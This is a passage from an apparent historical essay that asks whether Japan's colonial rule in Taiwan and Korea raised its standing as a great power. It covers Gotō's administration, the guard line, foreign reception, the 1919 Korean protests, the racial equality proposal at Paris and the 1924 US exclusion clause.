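Young Hee Suh (2016), in *New Turning Point of Ilchinhoe Studies*, doubts that the Iljinhoe ever spoke for most Koreans. Some members used tenants' complaints to take over the supervisors' jobs. The Japanese residency-general was also trying to cut the emperor's income, so the Iljinhoe's campaign against the household's taxes helped Japan whatever its members intended. Two leaders, Yi Yong-gu and Song Pyŏng-jun, came from outside the aristocracy, and Suh thinks they mainly wanted careers the old system had closed to them. Moon and Suh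 may both be right, since a man whom the *yangban* had shut out of office could want both equality and a post.

In 1907 the society helped lead the effort to force Kojong off the throne. Many members left, because ordinary Koreans increasingly saw the emperor as the symbol of national independence, and armed resisters began to attack those who stayed. In December 1909 the leaders petitioned for union with Japan. Suh attributes the petition partly to domestic rivalry, because the leaders hoped Japanese power would remove Yi Wan-yong's aristocratic cabinet, which still blocked them. Many provincial members resigned after the petition.

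The Iljinhoe's leaders got union without the reforms they had wanted from it. Their rival, Yi Wan-yong, signed the treaty. Article V promised peerages and money to Koreans who had performed "meritorious services", and Article VII offered government posts, as far as circumstances permitted, to qualified Koreans who accepted the new regime loyally. Japan was willing to reward individuals, but it did not want a mass organisation whose members knew how to withhold taxes. Soon after the annexation, it ordered the Iljinhoe to disband.

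## How Japan ruled Taiwan and Korea, and what foreigners saw

When Japan annexed Korea in August 1910, it told ten governments that Japanese rule would bring the country order and prosperity. By then it had governed Taiwan for fifteen years, and many foreigners thought it had done well there. The demonstration explanation also requires that foreigners heard of Japan's record early enough for it to influence their governments, but there was little to admire in Taiwan for the first few years.

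### An island Japan could barely afford

When Japanese troops landed in Taiwan in 1895, some of the islanders had already proclaimed a republic. It lasted only a few months, but the fighting went on much longer. Taiwan Review puts the dead of the conquest at about 7,000 Taiwanese soldiers and thousands of civilians. The figure for soldiers seems to come from Japanese troops' counts of bodies after battles. The civilian figure is much vaguer, partly because village militias did a lot of the fighting and their members were hard to tell from other villagers.

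The Finance Ministry had wanted Taiwan to pay for itself, as many British colonies did. But grants from Tokyo made up 72 per cent of the colonial government's budget in 1896 and 53 per cent in 1897, according to *The Interaction between the Fiscal Issue in Colony Taiwan and the Meiji Japan Government* (Cui, 2014). In January 1897 the prime minister, Matsukata Masayoshi, promised that the island would soon support itself. When it did not, he had to reconsider a land tax cut that the parties in the Diet badly wanted. Cui counts the quarrel over the cut among the causes of the Matsukata government's fall.

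The fullest insider account in English is *Japan as a Colonizer* by Nitobe Inazō (1912), an agricultural expert who had run the colony's industries bureau. He recalled that Taiwan needed about ten million yen a year but could raise only three million in taxes. Japan paid the rest until the Diet cut the subsidy to four million. Three governors came and went in thirty months. Some of Japan's best-known political writers proposed selling the island back to China or to another power, and Shirane (2022), in *Imperial Gateway*, finds that central government officials suggested selling it to a Western power in 1898. Those who favored a sale are unlikely to have believed that Japan's standing depended on having a colony, but they were evidently a minority, since the government kept Taiwan.

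### Gotō's administration

In early 1898 General Kodama Gentarō became governor-general of Taiwan and brought in Gotō Shinpei, a doctor and public health expert, to run the civil government. Kodama was often away on army business, so Gotō did most of the governing. They dismissed more than a thousand officials and transferred many of the army's duties to the police.

Gotō began by surveying the island. His surveyors found that farmers were cultivating nearly twice as much land as the Chinese records listed, according to Taiwan Today, and the new registers showed whom to tax. Maps of villages and lists of their residents also helped the police by making it harder for rebels to hide, according to a second Taiwan Today article, which notes that Taiwan had its first census in 1905, before Japan's home islands had one. Gotō also revived a Chinese system of mutual responsibility, *hokō* in Japanese,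 which grouped households in tens and hundreds and let the authorities punish a whole group for one member's offence.

Nitobe describes village constables in Taiwan who checked which children went to school, taught farmers about insect pests, supervised disinfection and watched every opium smoker. Some people in Japan had wanted to ban opium at once, and others to let the Chinese "smoke to death". Gotō instead made it a government monopoly and sold it only to registered addicts. The number of smokers fell from about 170,000 to 110,000 as older ones died and few younger ones replaced them. The policy probably did reduce addiction, but it also made money for the government, which was largely why Gotō had introduced the monopolies on opium, salt and camphor.

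Camphor, which manufacturers used in celluloid and smokeless gunpowder, brought in between 13 and 30 per cent of the revenue raised in Taiwan in most years from 1900 to 1907. The government also borrowed heavily for railways, harbours and the land survey, receiving 31.2 million yen from bonds between 1899 and 1905. Its local income grew fivefold in a decade.

| Year | Taxes (million yen) | Net income from monopolies (million yen) | Total raised in Taiwan (million yen) |
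|---|---|---|---|
| 1897 | 2.63 | 0.42 | 3.05 |
| 1900 | 3.27 | 2.63 | 5.90 |
| 1904 | 5.67 | 3.00 | 8.67 |
| 1907 | 8.54 | 7.00 | 15.54 |

According to the National Policy Foundation, a research institute in Taipei, Taiwan stopped depending on subsidies in 1904, though the original plan had allowed for them until 1910. This achievement was real, and it impressed foreigners more than any other, but Tokyo still paid for some projects in Taiwan. The home treasury paid the whole cost of enlarging the harbour at Keelung, 11.7 million yen by 1917, and about half the cost of a war in the mountains.

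Gotō also restored order more harshly than Nitobe suggested. Nitobe told Americans that the government had offered rebels safety and a livelihood if they gave up their arms, and that a young girl could now travel the length of the island outside the indigenous districts. He did not say how many people the government had killed. An 1898 decree let the authorities execute anyone they classed as a bandit. *Contextualizing Colonial Connections* (Hennessey, 2020) cites Gotō's own estimate that nearly 12,000 "bandits" died between 1898 and 1902.

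Gotō's total was 11,950. Troops and police killed 3,279 in operations, courts sentenced 2,998 to death, and the other 5,673 died in custody, officially because they had resisted their escorts. Gotō was responsible for the campaign and had no obvious reason to exaggerate these numbers. His government used "bandit" for both robbers and people fighting Japanese rule. A further rising in 1915, the Tapani Incident, led to thousands more Taiwanese deaths, according to Taiwan Review.

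### The guard line

The best camphor trees grew in the mountains, where some 120,000 indigenous people lived outside the ordinary administration. They attacked loggers who moved into their hunting grounds, often without paying the tolls that headmen had collected from earlier camphor workers. Roy (2021), in *Producing Colonial Difference at High Elevation*, traces how the government turned a chain of private guards around the camphor forests into a military frontier. Between 1899 and 1910, the number of guards rose from 774 to 4,502, and the official count of people killed each year in indigenous attacks fell from 531 to 42.

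Mochiji Rokusaburō, the official who set the policy, toured the frontier in late 1902 and recommended conciliating the peoples of the south and suppressing those of the north, where the camphor was. Roy quotes his argument that fighting them was not war, because they had no state, and that in international law they were "much closer to animals". Japan had spent decades seeking Western governments' acceptance as a full member of international society, and Mochiji was now using that society's rules to leave other people without protection. He also wrote that until Japan dealt with the mountains, it would not have "sufficient cause to boast to the outside world" of its ability to expand.

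By 1912 the guard line ran for 226 miles. Workers cleared a strip a hundred metres wide on either side of a path, and in places the police laid mines and strung electrified wire. Japanese inspectors controlled the current and did not tell the Taiwanese guards where the mines were. The government also cut off salt. In October 1903, 100 men from the village of Paalan, short of salt after years of embargo, went to meet neighbours who had promised to trade with them secretly. The neighbours killed 95 of them and took 27 heads to the local Japanese official, who seems to have expected them.

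From 1910 to 1914 the governor-general, Sakuma Samata, pushed the line inwards with as many as 12,000 men, shelling and burning villages that resisted. The campaign cost 16.24 million yen, more than the colony's entire local revenue in 1907.

The colonial Bureau of Aboriginal Affairs recorded 4,341 deaths on the government's side between 1896 and 1909, most of them Taiwanese guards and labourers. The only figure for indigenous losses is an estimate, little better than a guess, that their casualties were about 30 per cent of Japanese ones. Officials classed indigenous attacks in their statistics as "damage caused by savages", a category that left out the logging that had provoked them.

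### Selling the record abroad

Foreign readers learned about Taiwan mostly from people connected with its government. The most influential was Takekoshi Yosaburō, a popular historian and liberal member of the Diet. Kodama and Gotō invited him to tour the island, and the colonial government gave him a part-time post in May 1904. He made two short visits and published a long, admiring book in September 1905. An English translation, *Japanese Rule in Formosa*, appeared in London in 1907 with a preface by Gotō.

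Takekoshi wrote the original for Japanese readers. Hennessey shows that he was supporting Gotō's bill to make Taiwan a permanent colony outside the Japanese constitution. Takekoshi thought constitutional rights would teach the Taiwanese "to rise up in revolt against us". The translator, a Quaker missionary named George Braithwaite, left out the opening chapter and half the next, including a claim that the Japanese were better suited than white people to colonising the tropics. But he kept a passage recommending that Japan force its way into indigenous people's land because it could not "wait patiently until they throw off barbarism". Hennessey infers that nobody censored the translation carefully before it went abroad.

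Reviewers mostly believed Takekoshi, and none seriously questioned his facts. The *Spectator*'s reviewer called Japan's work in Taiwan a success and cited the colony's financial independence. Alleyne Ireland, who had toured the Asian colonies for the University of Chicago, thought Japan had handled opium better than any other great power with possessions in East Asia. The political scientist Henry Jones Ford compared Taiwan with America's own colonies and concluded that the Japanese "have chosen the better way". The reviewers did notice the book's bias, and Ireland complained of "an uncomfortable sense of special pleading". The *Spectator*'s reviewer was also alarmed by Takekoshi's suggestion that a private company should clear the mountains, and feared something close to extermination.

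A remark in the *Spectator* does not fit easily with the explanation that Japan gained great-power status by demonstrating that it could rule colonies. Takekoshi had assumed that the British looked down on Japanese colonial rule, and the reviewer replied that "our opinion is simply in suspense". Britain had by then been Japan's ally for five years and had kept an embassy in Tokyo since 1905, yet the reviewer still treated Japan's fitness to rule a colony as an open question.

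Hennessey thinks the book was instrumental in making Americans see Japan as a model colonial power. It certainly gave specialists a source to cite, but newspapers had published this view earlier. In September 1904 *The Times* and *The New York Times* ran the same long article on the "savage island" that Japan had transformed. The next month *The New York Times* wrote that Japan's efficiency against Russia was so impressive that people might overlook "the remarkable work she has been doing in Formosa". The writer hoped that readers impressed by the Japanese army would notice the colony too. Americans were also interested because they were looking for advice on how to govern the Philippines.

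Nitobe addressed that interest when he spoke to an American university audience in 1911. He said that officials from the Philippines had come to study the opium system and had left satisfied. He described the electric fence openly, conceding that it "may sound very savage to you", and said that Japan moved it further in each year. He seems to have expected sympathy, which suggests how much violence an audience in a colonial power would then accept as ordinary government. He ended by asking Americans not to be misled by critics, one of whom had written that the Taiwanese were very dissatisfied. He argued that American farmers would also suggest improvements to President Taft's administration if a stranger pressed them, a poor comparison because the farmers could vote against Taft.

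For Korea, the Japanese authorities in Seoul published annual reports in English on "reforms and progress", full of figures for schools, courts, roads and hospitals. The largest single effort was the Japan–British Exhibition, which ran in west London from May to October 1910 and drew about eight million visits. Japan annexed Korea while the exhibition was still open. There were displays on Taiwan and Korea, and a group of indigenous Taiwanese lived on the site in a mock village, in public view. European empires had long exhibited their subjects in this way, and Japan was now presenting itself as another country with "natives" to show, although some Japanese visitors found such villages embarrassing.

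Some foreigners had complaints about Japanese rule. The European traveller whose account appeared in Dutch as *Formosa, de eerste kolonie van Japan* (1909) sympathised with the colonial government and got much of his information from it, but he disliked its officials' arrogance. Merchants' complaints were more concrete. According to Shirane, Japan was able to keep Taiwan in 1895 by assuring the Western powers of commercial access to the island and free shipping in the strait. The camphor monopoly then took a profitable export out of foreign hands, and Japan's tariffs had much the same effect on imports, which is why Millard cited Taiwan when he warned about Korea. Traders who had done business in Taiwan could therefore be especially unhappy at the prospect of another Japanese colony.

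### The righteous armies

When Japan disbanded the Korean army in the summer of 1907, many of the soldiers took their weapons into the hills and joined bands that called themselves righteous armies. F. A. McKenzie, a journalist for a London newspaper, was in Seoul that September and heard refugees describe Japanese troops destroying whole districts. He did not believe them at first because, as he explains in *The Tragedy of Korea* (1908), he had accompanied the Japanese army in the war with Russia and admired its discipline.

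McKenzie had a proclamation from the Japanese commander, General Hasegawa Yoshimichi. In it, Hasegawa promised pardons to rebels who surrendered, but said that villages whose people joined or sheltered them would be "held collectively responsible and punished with rigour". The Residency-General refused McKenzie a passport for the interior. He went anyway, and the acting British consul-general sent a letter after him warning that British subjects travelling without a passport could be arrested. At first he rode through prosperous country that the rising had barely touched. When he asked where the fighting was, people told him that the Japanese had been to I-Chhon and burned many villages there. His book includes a photograph of the remains of a village inn.

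McKenzie is a valuable witness because he began by doubting the story and went to see for himself, but he could not count the dead across several provinces alone. The Japanese army's own history of the campaign, compiled in 1913, records 17,779 insurgents killed between 1907 and 1911, against 136 Japanese dead. The Korean figure adds up what units reported after each engagement, so it depends on soldiers' judgment of who was an insurgent. The same history lists only 3,706 Koreans wounded. In most wars the wounded outnumber the dead, so these figures suggest that troops killed wounded men or prisoners, or counted dead villagers as rebels. The history gives no separate total for civilians, and the real number of Korean deaths may well have been higher.

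These reports reached English-speaking readers, but many preferred the official version. McKenzie's *Korea's Fight for Freedom* (1920) includes a complaint by another journalist, E. J. Harrison, that commentators in Tokyo, London and New York rebuked eyewitnesses for believing what they had seen instead of the Residency-General's figures. Japan's publicity had evidently influenced some writers on foreign affairs.

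### March 1919

On 1 March 1919, as crowds gathered in Seoul for the funeral of the former emperor Kojong, Korean leaders issued a declaration of independence. Perhaps a million people joined demonstrations over the following weeks, most of them unarmed. Governor-General Hasegawa, who had threatened the villages in 1907, was in charge, and his police and soldiers fired on crowds. In April, troops killed about thirty people at Cheam-ni, a village south of Seoul, many of them in a church that the soldiers then burned. An American consular official and a missionary reached the village the next day.

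Estimates of the dead differ by a factor of more than ten:

- The Japanese authorities counted 553, from the reports of the police and gendarmes who had done much of the shooting.
- The exiled historian Pak Ŭn-sik gave 7,509 in a book he published in Shanghai in 1920. He relied on newspapers and on reports that Koreans sent abroad, which he could not check.
- South Korea's National Institute of Korean History arrived at between 725 and 934 in 2019, after compiling a database of individual protests from Japanese police and court records, missionaries' papers and other documents.

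Many general histories repeat Pak's figure of about 7,500. The institute's range is the best supported because it is based on incidents readers can look up, but it omits unrecorded deaths, including those of people who died later of wounds or in prison. The official figure is almost certainly too low.

### What the praise and the criticism changed

Foreign praise for Japan's rule in Taiwan came too late to explain much of Japan's rise. The earliest favourable newspaper articles that Hennessey cites date from the autumn of 1904. By then Britain had given up its consular courts in Japan and become Japan's ally, and its ministers had argued about the alliance for months without citing Taiwan. Some people in London may have heard good reports of Gotō earlier, but in 1898 they would also have heard that Japan was thinking of getting rid of Taiwan.

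The remaining cases are the embassy of 1905 and the powers' acceptance of Japanese control in Korea. Given the timing, Japan's colonial reputation could have had some influence on these. A minister who had read that Japan governed Taiwan well would have found it easier to convince himself, or a parliament, that it would govern Korea well. But judging from the surviving arguments, neither the American nor the British government used Taiwan to justify its decision, and neither needed to. Roosevelt had decided by January 1905 that he could not help Korea, citing its military weakness, and the British wanted help in India.

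The opium monopoly is the clearest case of a foreign government considering a Japanese colonial policy on its merits. American officials who visited Taiwan admired Gotō's work, and he was an acknowledged expert on opium, but the United States did not adopt his system in the Philippines. In 1905 Congress passed a law that banned opium in the islands from 1908, except for medical use. Nitobe still predicted in 1911 that the Philippines would adopt Taiwan's system.

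Foreign criticism of Japanese rule had no more effect on the powers than praise did. Ernest Bethell, a British editor in Seoul, attacked the protectorate in his newspapers, and Japanese officials could not censor him because he was subject only to British courts. At Japan's request, the British authorities tried him twice in Seoul, and in 1908 a British judge sent him to prison for three weeks. Foreign merchants fared better than critics, because Japan had them in mind when it froze Korea's tariff at the annexation. None of the powers set conditions on Japan's treatment of Koreans.

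In the spring of 1919, while troops were shooting demonstrators in Korea, Japan's delegates were representing one of the five principal powers at the Paris peace conference. The news from Korea embarrassed them, but Japan kept its place, and in 1920 it took a permanent seat on the council of the League of Nations. Only Japan's own government responded. It replaced Hasegawa with Admiral Saitō Makoto, who abolished flogging, allowed some Korean newspapers and looked for support among the Korean elite, partly because Tokyo knew that foreigners were watching.

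## Comparisons with other states and with Japan's later treatment

All five principal powers at the Paris peace conference of 1919 had colonies, but a few other states had great-power rank without colonies overseas, and several had colonies without the rank. Diplomatic papers show what officials in London and Washington said about Japan, but these comparisons give a better idea of how they would have treated a Japan without Taiwan and Korea. Japan's treatment after 1905 is also useful evidence. It kept its empire for another forty years, so if the empire had made it an equal, other states should have gone on treating it as one.

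### Colonies and rank in 1912

The table uses Oppenheim's 1912 list of great powers and groups selected states by whether they ruled overseas colonies at the time.

| | Colonies overseas | No colonies overseas |
|---|---|---|
| Great power | Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United States | Austria-Hungary, Russia |
| Not a great power | Netherlands, Portugal, Belgium, Spain | Siam, Ethiopia, China, Persia |

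The Netherlands ruled nearly forty million people in the East Indies, about seven times its own population. Other Europeans admired the results. J. W. B. Money, a lawyer from Calcutta, published a book in 1861 that presented Java as a model colony. Yet this reputation for good colonial government did not restore the Dutch to the ranks of the great powers, which they had left in the eighteenth century.

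Portugal's colonies mostly brought it trouble with stronger states. In January 1890 Britain threatened to withdraw its legation from Lisbon unless Portuguese forces left territory between Angola and Mozambique, and they left. In 1898 Britain and Germany negotiated over Portugal's colonies without Portugal. Sugawara mentions that Balfour, again standing in for Salisbury, had to deal with these talks.

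The amount of land made no difference either. According to Barnhart (2014), *Status Competition and Territorial Aggression*, Belgium acquired about 2.3 million square kilometres during the partition of Africa, Germany about 1.4 million and Portugal 909,000. Belgium did not become a great power even though it acquired more land than Germany, which was already a great power before it owned any of this land.

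Austria-Hungary had no overseas colonies but remained a great power until it collapsed in 1918. It did rule many people who had not chosen its government, and from 1878 it ran Bosnia much as other states ran colonies. Russia had built its empire overland. These two cases show that a great power did not need overseas territory, but not that a state could become one without ruling other peoples. None of the eight states on Oppenheim's list had done so.

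Population and military strength distinguish the great powers from the other states here better than colonies do. Austria-Hungary had about fifty million people and a large conscript army, while Portugal and the Netherlands had about six million people each.

Suzuki could fairly object that Austria-Hungary never had to prove it was civilized. His argument is about outsiders, so the comparison also needs states from outside Europe.

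### Siam and Ethiopia

Siam, now Thailand, is the best comparison for legal equality. Its 1855 treaty with Britain allowed British consular courts and capped import duties at 3 per cent, and other states, including Japan, obtained similar terms. Japan gained the right to run consular courts in Siam in 1898, a year before foreign consular courts closed in Japan, and could keep them until Siam had finished reforming its laws.

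Siam's kings reorganised the courts and hired foreign lawyers to help write new codes. They also gave up land in exchange for legal concessions. In 1907 Siam ceded provinces in western Cambodia to France, which let Siamese courts try France's Asian subjects. In 1909 Siam gave up its claims to four Malay states, and Britain agreed to transfer British subjects to Siamese jurisdiction in stages. Siam was gaining legal rights as it lost subject territory, whereas textbooks describe Japan as gaining both.

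Siam joined the First World War in 1917 and sent a small force to France. Minutes published by the Office of the Historian list two Siamese princes among the delegates at a full session of the Paris Peace Conference. The United States agreed to give up its consular courts in Siam in 1920, and Britain and France followed in 1925. All three kept a right to take cases back from Siamese courts until Siam had completed its legal codes, and the last restrictions ended only in the late 1930s.

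A non-European state could therefore win legal equality without colonies, but Siam took at least 25 years longer than Japan. Siam finished its legal codes later, had almost no navy and held no colonies, and we cannot tell from one case which of these caused the delay. The lack of colonies is the least likely cause, since Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan before Japan acquired Taiwan.

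Turkey's experience also suggests that ruling others did not help. The Ottoman Empire governed Arabs, Greeks and many other peoples for centuries, but the powers gave up their consular courts there only in 1923, in the Treaty of Lausanne. By then Turkey had lost its Arab provinces but had just beaten a Greek army that Britain had encouraged.

Ethiopia was more like Japan in that it both defeated a European great power and conquered other peoples. On 1 March 1896 the army of Emperor Menelik II defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa, and that October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence. Menelik's generals also took several kingdoms to the south, including Kaffa in 1897, and settled soldiers there to live off the local farmers. These successes brought Ethiopia neither great-power rank nor legal equality, while Italy remained a great power despite its defeat. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy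 agreed on their respective interests in Ethiopia among themselves and told Menelik afterwards. In 1908 Ethiopia signed a treaty that gave French citizens consular jurisdiction, and other foreigners claimed the same right.

Ethiopia's one victory at Adwa was not enough to make it a great power. Menelik could defend his highlands, but he had no navy and little industry, and no European government needed his help or feared his army outside the region. Japan could give an ally much more help and do an enemy more damage. It also had legal codes and courts that Ethiopia lacked, so the contrast fits both the legal reform and military explanations for Japan's status.

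These cases show that colonies did not guarantee great-power rank and that states could gain legal equality without them. They do not rule out the narrower claim that a non-European state needed subject peoples to become a great power. Testing that claim would require a non-European country with modern courts, a powerful fleet and no subjects abroad, and there wasn't one. Because Japan was the only non-Western great power, the comparison cannot separate the effect of its colonies from the effects of its navy and law codes.

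### What research on status has found

Because there are few cases to compare, political scientists have studied status and conflict more widely. Most of their work concerns why states expand. Barnhart argues that France and Germany began the scramble for Africa because other powers had questioned their rank. France took Tunisia in 1881, ten years after its defeat by Prussia. Bismarck had long opposed colonies, but in 1884 he claimed several territories in Africa after Britain treated a German inquiry about one of them with disdain. In Barnhart's account, neither government expected much profit, and both weakened their position in Europe.

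Records of territorial changes between 1816 and 2000 show that great powers that had lost land against their will were more likely to try to take territory later, and that they usually took it from a weaker third state instead of the one that had humiliated them. Japan after the Triple Intervention fits this pattern only loosely. It took Korea, a weaker third state, but it had already wanted control there before the intervention. It also went to war with Russia, one of the three powers that had humiliated it.

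The argument has a weakness that also matters for Japan's later history. Blankenship (2016), in *Article Review 62*, points out that it does not explain why France waited a decade to respond. It also offers no way to predict which events will humiliate a government. Germany's claims in Africa contradicted Britain's earlier statements about its rights there, yet the British apologised to the Germans.

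Even if Barnhart is right, France and Germany were already great powers and wanted other governments to keep seeing them that way. Their cases are much better evidence that states seek colonies for status than that colonies confer it.

Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) comes closer to testing effects. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book, he finds that states care most about their standing among a local group of peers, and that conflicts fought for status generally raise it. But Renshon measures the effect of conflict, and Japan's wars brought both victories and colonies, so his findings can't separate the effect of colonies from that of victory. In *The Belligerent Bear* (2023), Pål Røren argues that Renshon infers status from indirect indicators and correlations, which are weak evidence of whether other states thought more of the one that fought.

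Røren proposes instead to read what people in other countries said and to ask which group is judging the state. He describes world politics as a set of clubs with different standards, so the same war may raise a state's standing in one and lower it in another. His example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. The other members of the G-8, a group of large industrial states, suspended Russia, but its position on the United Nations Security Council did not change. American opinion writers condemned the seizure but also began to describe Russia as a rival great power, having earlier treated it as a fallen one.

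### Equal governments, unwelcome people

*Japan and the British World, 1904-14* (Heere, 2016) dates Japan's arrival among the great powers to 27 May 1905, the day its navy met Russia's Baltic Fleet at Tsushima, between Korea and Japan. *The Times* concluded from the battle that Japan had proved itself Europe's equal "judged by every standard of modern civilization". This suggests that some British observers saw military success itself as evidence of civilization and did not need a colony to confirm it.

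Two weeks before the battle, labour organisations in San Francisco had founded the Japanese and Korean Exclusion League to stop immigration from both countries. Its members evidently saw no important difference between the Japanese and the Koreans, whom Japan was about to rule.

In October 1906 the San Francisco school board ordered Japanese pupils, who numbered fewer than a hundred, to attend a separate school with Chinese children. The Japanese government protested. President Roosevelt called the order a "wicked absurdity" in his annual message and asked Congress to let Japanese immigrants become citizens, but Congress did not. *The United States, Japan and the Pacific Ocean* describes anti-American demonstrations in Japan, a war scare in the United States and new work on the defences of Hawaii and Manila Bay.

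The two governments resolved the dispute by limiting migration. In February 1907 San Francisco agreed to take Japanese children back, and Japan promised to stop labourers leaving for the American mainland. Washington also stopped Japanese labourers in Hawaii from moving on to California. Notes exchanged up to early 1908 settled the details of the Gentlemen's Agreement, under which Japan would refuse passports to new labourers, but those already in America could bring their families.

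Canada followed much the same course. In September 1907 a crowd in Vancouver attacked the Chinese and Japanese districts, and the Canadian government sent a minister to Tokyo. Hayashi Tadasu, who had signed both alliance treaties with Britain and was now Japan's foreign minister, agreed to limit new labourers to about four hundred a year.

China could not get such terms. The United States had barred Chinese labourers by law since 1882, and a Chinese boycott of American goods in 1905 and 1906 did not end the ban. Japan's fleet worried Washington, so the Americans negotiated and let Tokyo present the restriction as its own decision. Japan's rank therefore affected how North Americans kept Japanese migrants out more than whether they kept them out. American newspapers had been praising Japan's record in Taiwan since 1904, but that record did not calm California's voters.

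### The racial equality proposal

In late 1918 the Japanese government decided to raise the issue of racial discrimination at the peace conference, where the victors planned to create a League of Nations. The fullest study is Naoko Shimazu's Oxford thesis, *The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference* (1995). Shimazu finds three motives. Japan wanted to secure its position as the only non-white great power. The prime minister, Hara Takashi, needed something he could show to politicians who distrusted the League. The Foreign Ministry also hoped to ease the restrictions on Japanese emigrants. Shimazu argues that Japan did not originally intend to demand equality for all races.

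The delegates Makino Nobuaki and Chinda Sutemi first took two drafts to Colonel Edward House, President Woodrow Wilson's adviser. Wilson liked one enough to offer to present it himself, but the British objected on behalf of their self-governing dominions. On 13 February 1919 Makino proposed a version to the commission drafting the League's Covenant, as an addition to an article on religious freedom. It would have committed members to give the nationals of other member states, as soon as possible, "equal and just treatment in every respect", without distinction of race or nationality in law or in fact.

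The promise of equal treatment covered foreigners from League member states, so it would not have protected Koreans from Japan's colonial government, whose troops began firing on demonstrators a few weeks later. Makino told the commission that he was not proposing to achieve equal treatment at once. Most members preferred to drop the whole article, including the clause on religion.

The Japanese government told its delegates to try again. They spent March and early April negotiating with the dominions, and found that the main obstacle was the Australian prime minister, William Morris Hughes. Hughes believed that any such clause would threaten Australia's right to keep out Asian immigrants, and he refused every compromise. General Louis Botha of South Africa told Makino in confidence that he thought Hughes was mad.

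The version that Makino presented on 11 April added a phrase to the preamble of the Covenant that endorsed "the principle of equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals" but did not mention race. Lord Robert Cecil, for Britain, replied that the words were either meaningless or an invitation to interfere in members' domestic affairs. According to Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace*, a digest of the commission's minutes, Cecil added that Japan would have a permanent place on the League's Council and so was already completely equal to the other great powers.

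Chinda answered that if the commission rejected the phrase, the Japanese public would see this as proof that members were not equal. The Italian prime minister, Vittorio Orlando, thought that it might have been better not to raise the question, but that the commission could now only say yes. Léon Bourgeois of France said the principle was indisputably just. Wellington Koo of China also spoke in favour, although China was opposing Japan's claims in Shandong at the same conference.

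President Wilson asked the Japanese to let the matter rest, because a public debate would stir up the prejudices he wanted to quiet. They asked for a vote. Seventeen of the nineteen members were present, and Shimazu lists eleven in favour:

- two each from Japan, France and Italy
- one each from Brazil, China, Greece, Serbia and Czechoslovakia

The chairman did not call for votes against. The other six members were Cecil, the two Americans and the delegates of Poland, Portugal and Romania.

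Wilson then ruled that the amendment had failed, because a decision needed unanimity when opposition was so strong. Makino questioned this. The commission had just chosen Geneva as the League's seat by a majority, and the Ashburton Guardian's *Peace Conference* (1919) reported that the French press accused Wilson of changing the rule to suit himself. Florence Wilson's digest identifies the choice of Geneva as the commission's only decision by simple majority, so unanimity was the usual practice. But the ruling also let the United States defeat the proposal without voting against it.

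Shimazu thinks Wilson mainly wanted to keep British support for the League and saw giving up the Japanese clause as a small concession in return. Opposition in California mattered less to him, though it worried House. If Shimazu is right, Japan lost because Wilson needed Britain and its dominions more than he needed Japan. A cable of 19 April, preserved in Papers Past, reported calls in the Japanese press to leave the League and set up a Monroe Doctrine for Asia. Makino restated the principle at the full conference on 28 April but did not press for another vote.

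### What Japan received instead

The conference was much more generous with territory. In 1914 Japan had taken Germany's leased port in the Chinese province of Shandong and its Pacific islands north of the equator. In 1917 Britain secretly agreed to support Japan's claims to both, in return for Japan's support for British claims to German islands south of the equator. On 30 April 1919 the conference gave Japan Germany's rights in Shandong. The islands (the Marianas, Carolines and Marshalls) became a League mandate, which Japan governed under international supervision instead of annexing.

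This is strong evidence for the exchange explanation, because the two allies each agreed to the other's gains in writing, and Britain kept its word. It also shows that such a bargain had little to do with equality in a wider sense. The same British government was willing to support Japanese rule over Pacific islanders but not a phrase about just treatment for Japanese nationals. The phrase threatened white voters in Australia, but the islands north of the equator did not belong to anyone Britain had to please.

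Japan's rank at Paris also had limits. Japan began the conference as one of five great powers, with two seats on the main council of ten. In late March the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and Italy began to meet without Japan as a council of four. Lloyd George, the British prime minister, explained that they were discussing purely European questions and would invite the Japanese when their interests came up. This was a reasonable description of much of the agenda, and Japan had not fought on the western front. But Japanese military representatives reported home that their country was not really one of the great powers. The conference consulted Japan on East Asia and the Pacific, where Japan had ships and territory, and largely ignored it on other regions.

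Frederick Dickinson's *"Nanyō" in the Rise of a Global Japan, 1919–1931* describes how Japan kept its high standing in the 1920s while giving up some of what it had taken. Hara said in 1920 that the country now had to rely on international trade for its strength. In 1922 Japan withdrew its troops from Shandong and from Siberia, where it had intervened after the Russian Revolution. It kept its Council seat and its embassies. Dickinson argues that Japanese leaders joined the decade's treaties because helping to build the new order was the surest way to keep their place in it. If so, they had found a route to status that did not depend on new colonies, though they did not intend to give up the old ones.

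### The end of the alliance and the Act of 1924

By the summer of 1921, Britain's alliance with Japan had lost much of its purpose, since Russia had collapsed and Germany had no fleet. The United States also disliked the treaty. Britain's dominions disagreed about whether to renew it. Canada wanted to let it lapse for the sake of relations with Washington. Hughes, who had done most to defeat the racial equality proposal, wanted to renew it because an allied Japan was less likely to attack Australia.

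Balfour led the British delegation at the Washington Conference that winter. He had once opposed the Anglo-Japanese alliance but now valued it for the defence of Australasia as well as India. According to Sugawara, Balfour tried to replace it with an agreement between Britain, Japan and the United States that would have allowed two of them to revive a defensive alliance. Neither Japan nor the United States supported the plan. In December 1921 the three countries signed the Four-Power Treaty with France, which promised only consultation, and the Anglo-Japanese alliance ended when the treaty came into force in 1923.

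Japan kept its great-power rank despite losing its ally. A second treaty limited British, American and Japanese battleships to a ratio of 5:5:3, with France and Italy well below. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, but it placed their country third in the world in battleships, the measure that had interested Selborne in 1901. A third treaty, signed by nine states, bound Japan and the others to respect China's independence and territory.

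The United States dealt with Japanese immigrants very differently. In 1922 its Supreme Court confirmed that Japanese people could not be naturalised, because the law reserved naturalisation for white people and people of African descent. In the spring of 1924, while drafting immigration quotas for each country, Congress added a clause that excluded anyone ineligible for citizenship. Most other Asians were already barred, so the clause was plainly aimed at the Japanese.

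A quota would have admitted at most a couple of hundred Japanese a year. The ambassador, Hanihara Masanao, warned that the clause could have "grave consequences". Undecided senators took this as a threat, and the Senate voted 76 to 2 against recognising the Gentlemen's Agreement. President Calvin Coolidge disliked the clause but signed the Act in May. Nitobe, who had once lectured Americans on Japan's success in Taiwan, vowed not to return to the United States while the law stood.

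By 1924 Japan had a permanent seat on the League Council, the third-largest navy and an empire that included Taiwan, Korea, southern Sakhalin and the Pacific mandate. The US Congress still ended the Gentlemen's Agreement, which Japan valued mainly because it spared the country an openly racial law. Japan's power had protected its people from such a law in 1907, when Roosevelt feared a war, but in 1924 Congress did not fear Japan enough to refrain from passing one.

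### Manchuria

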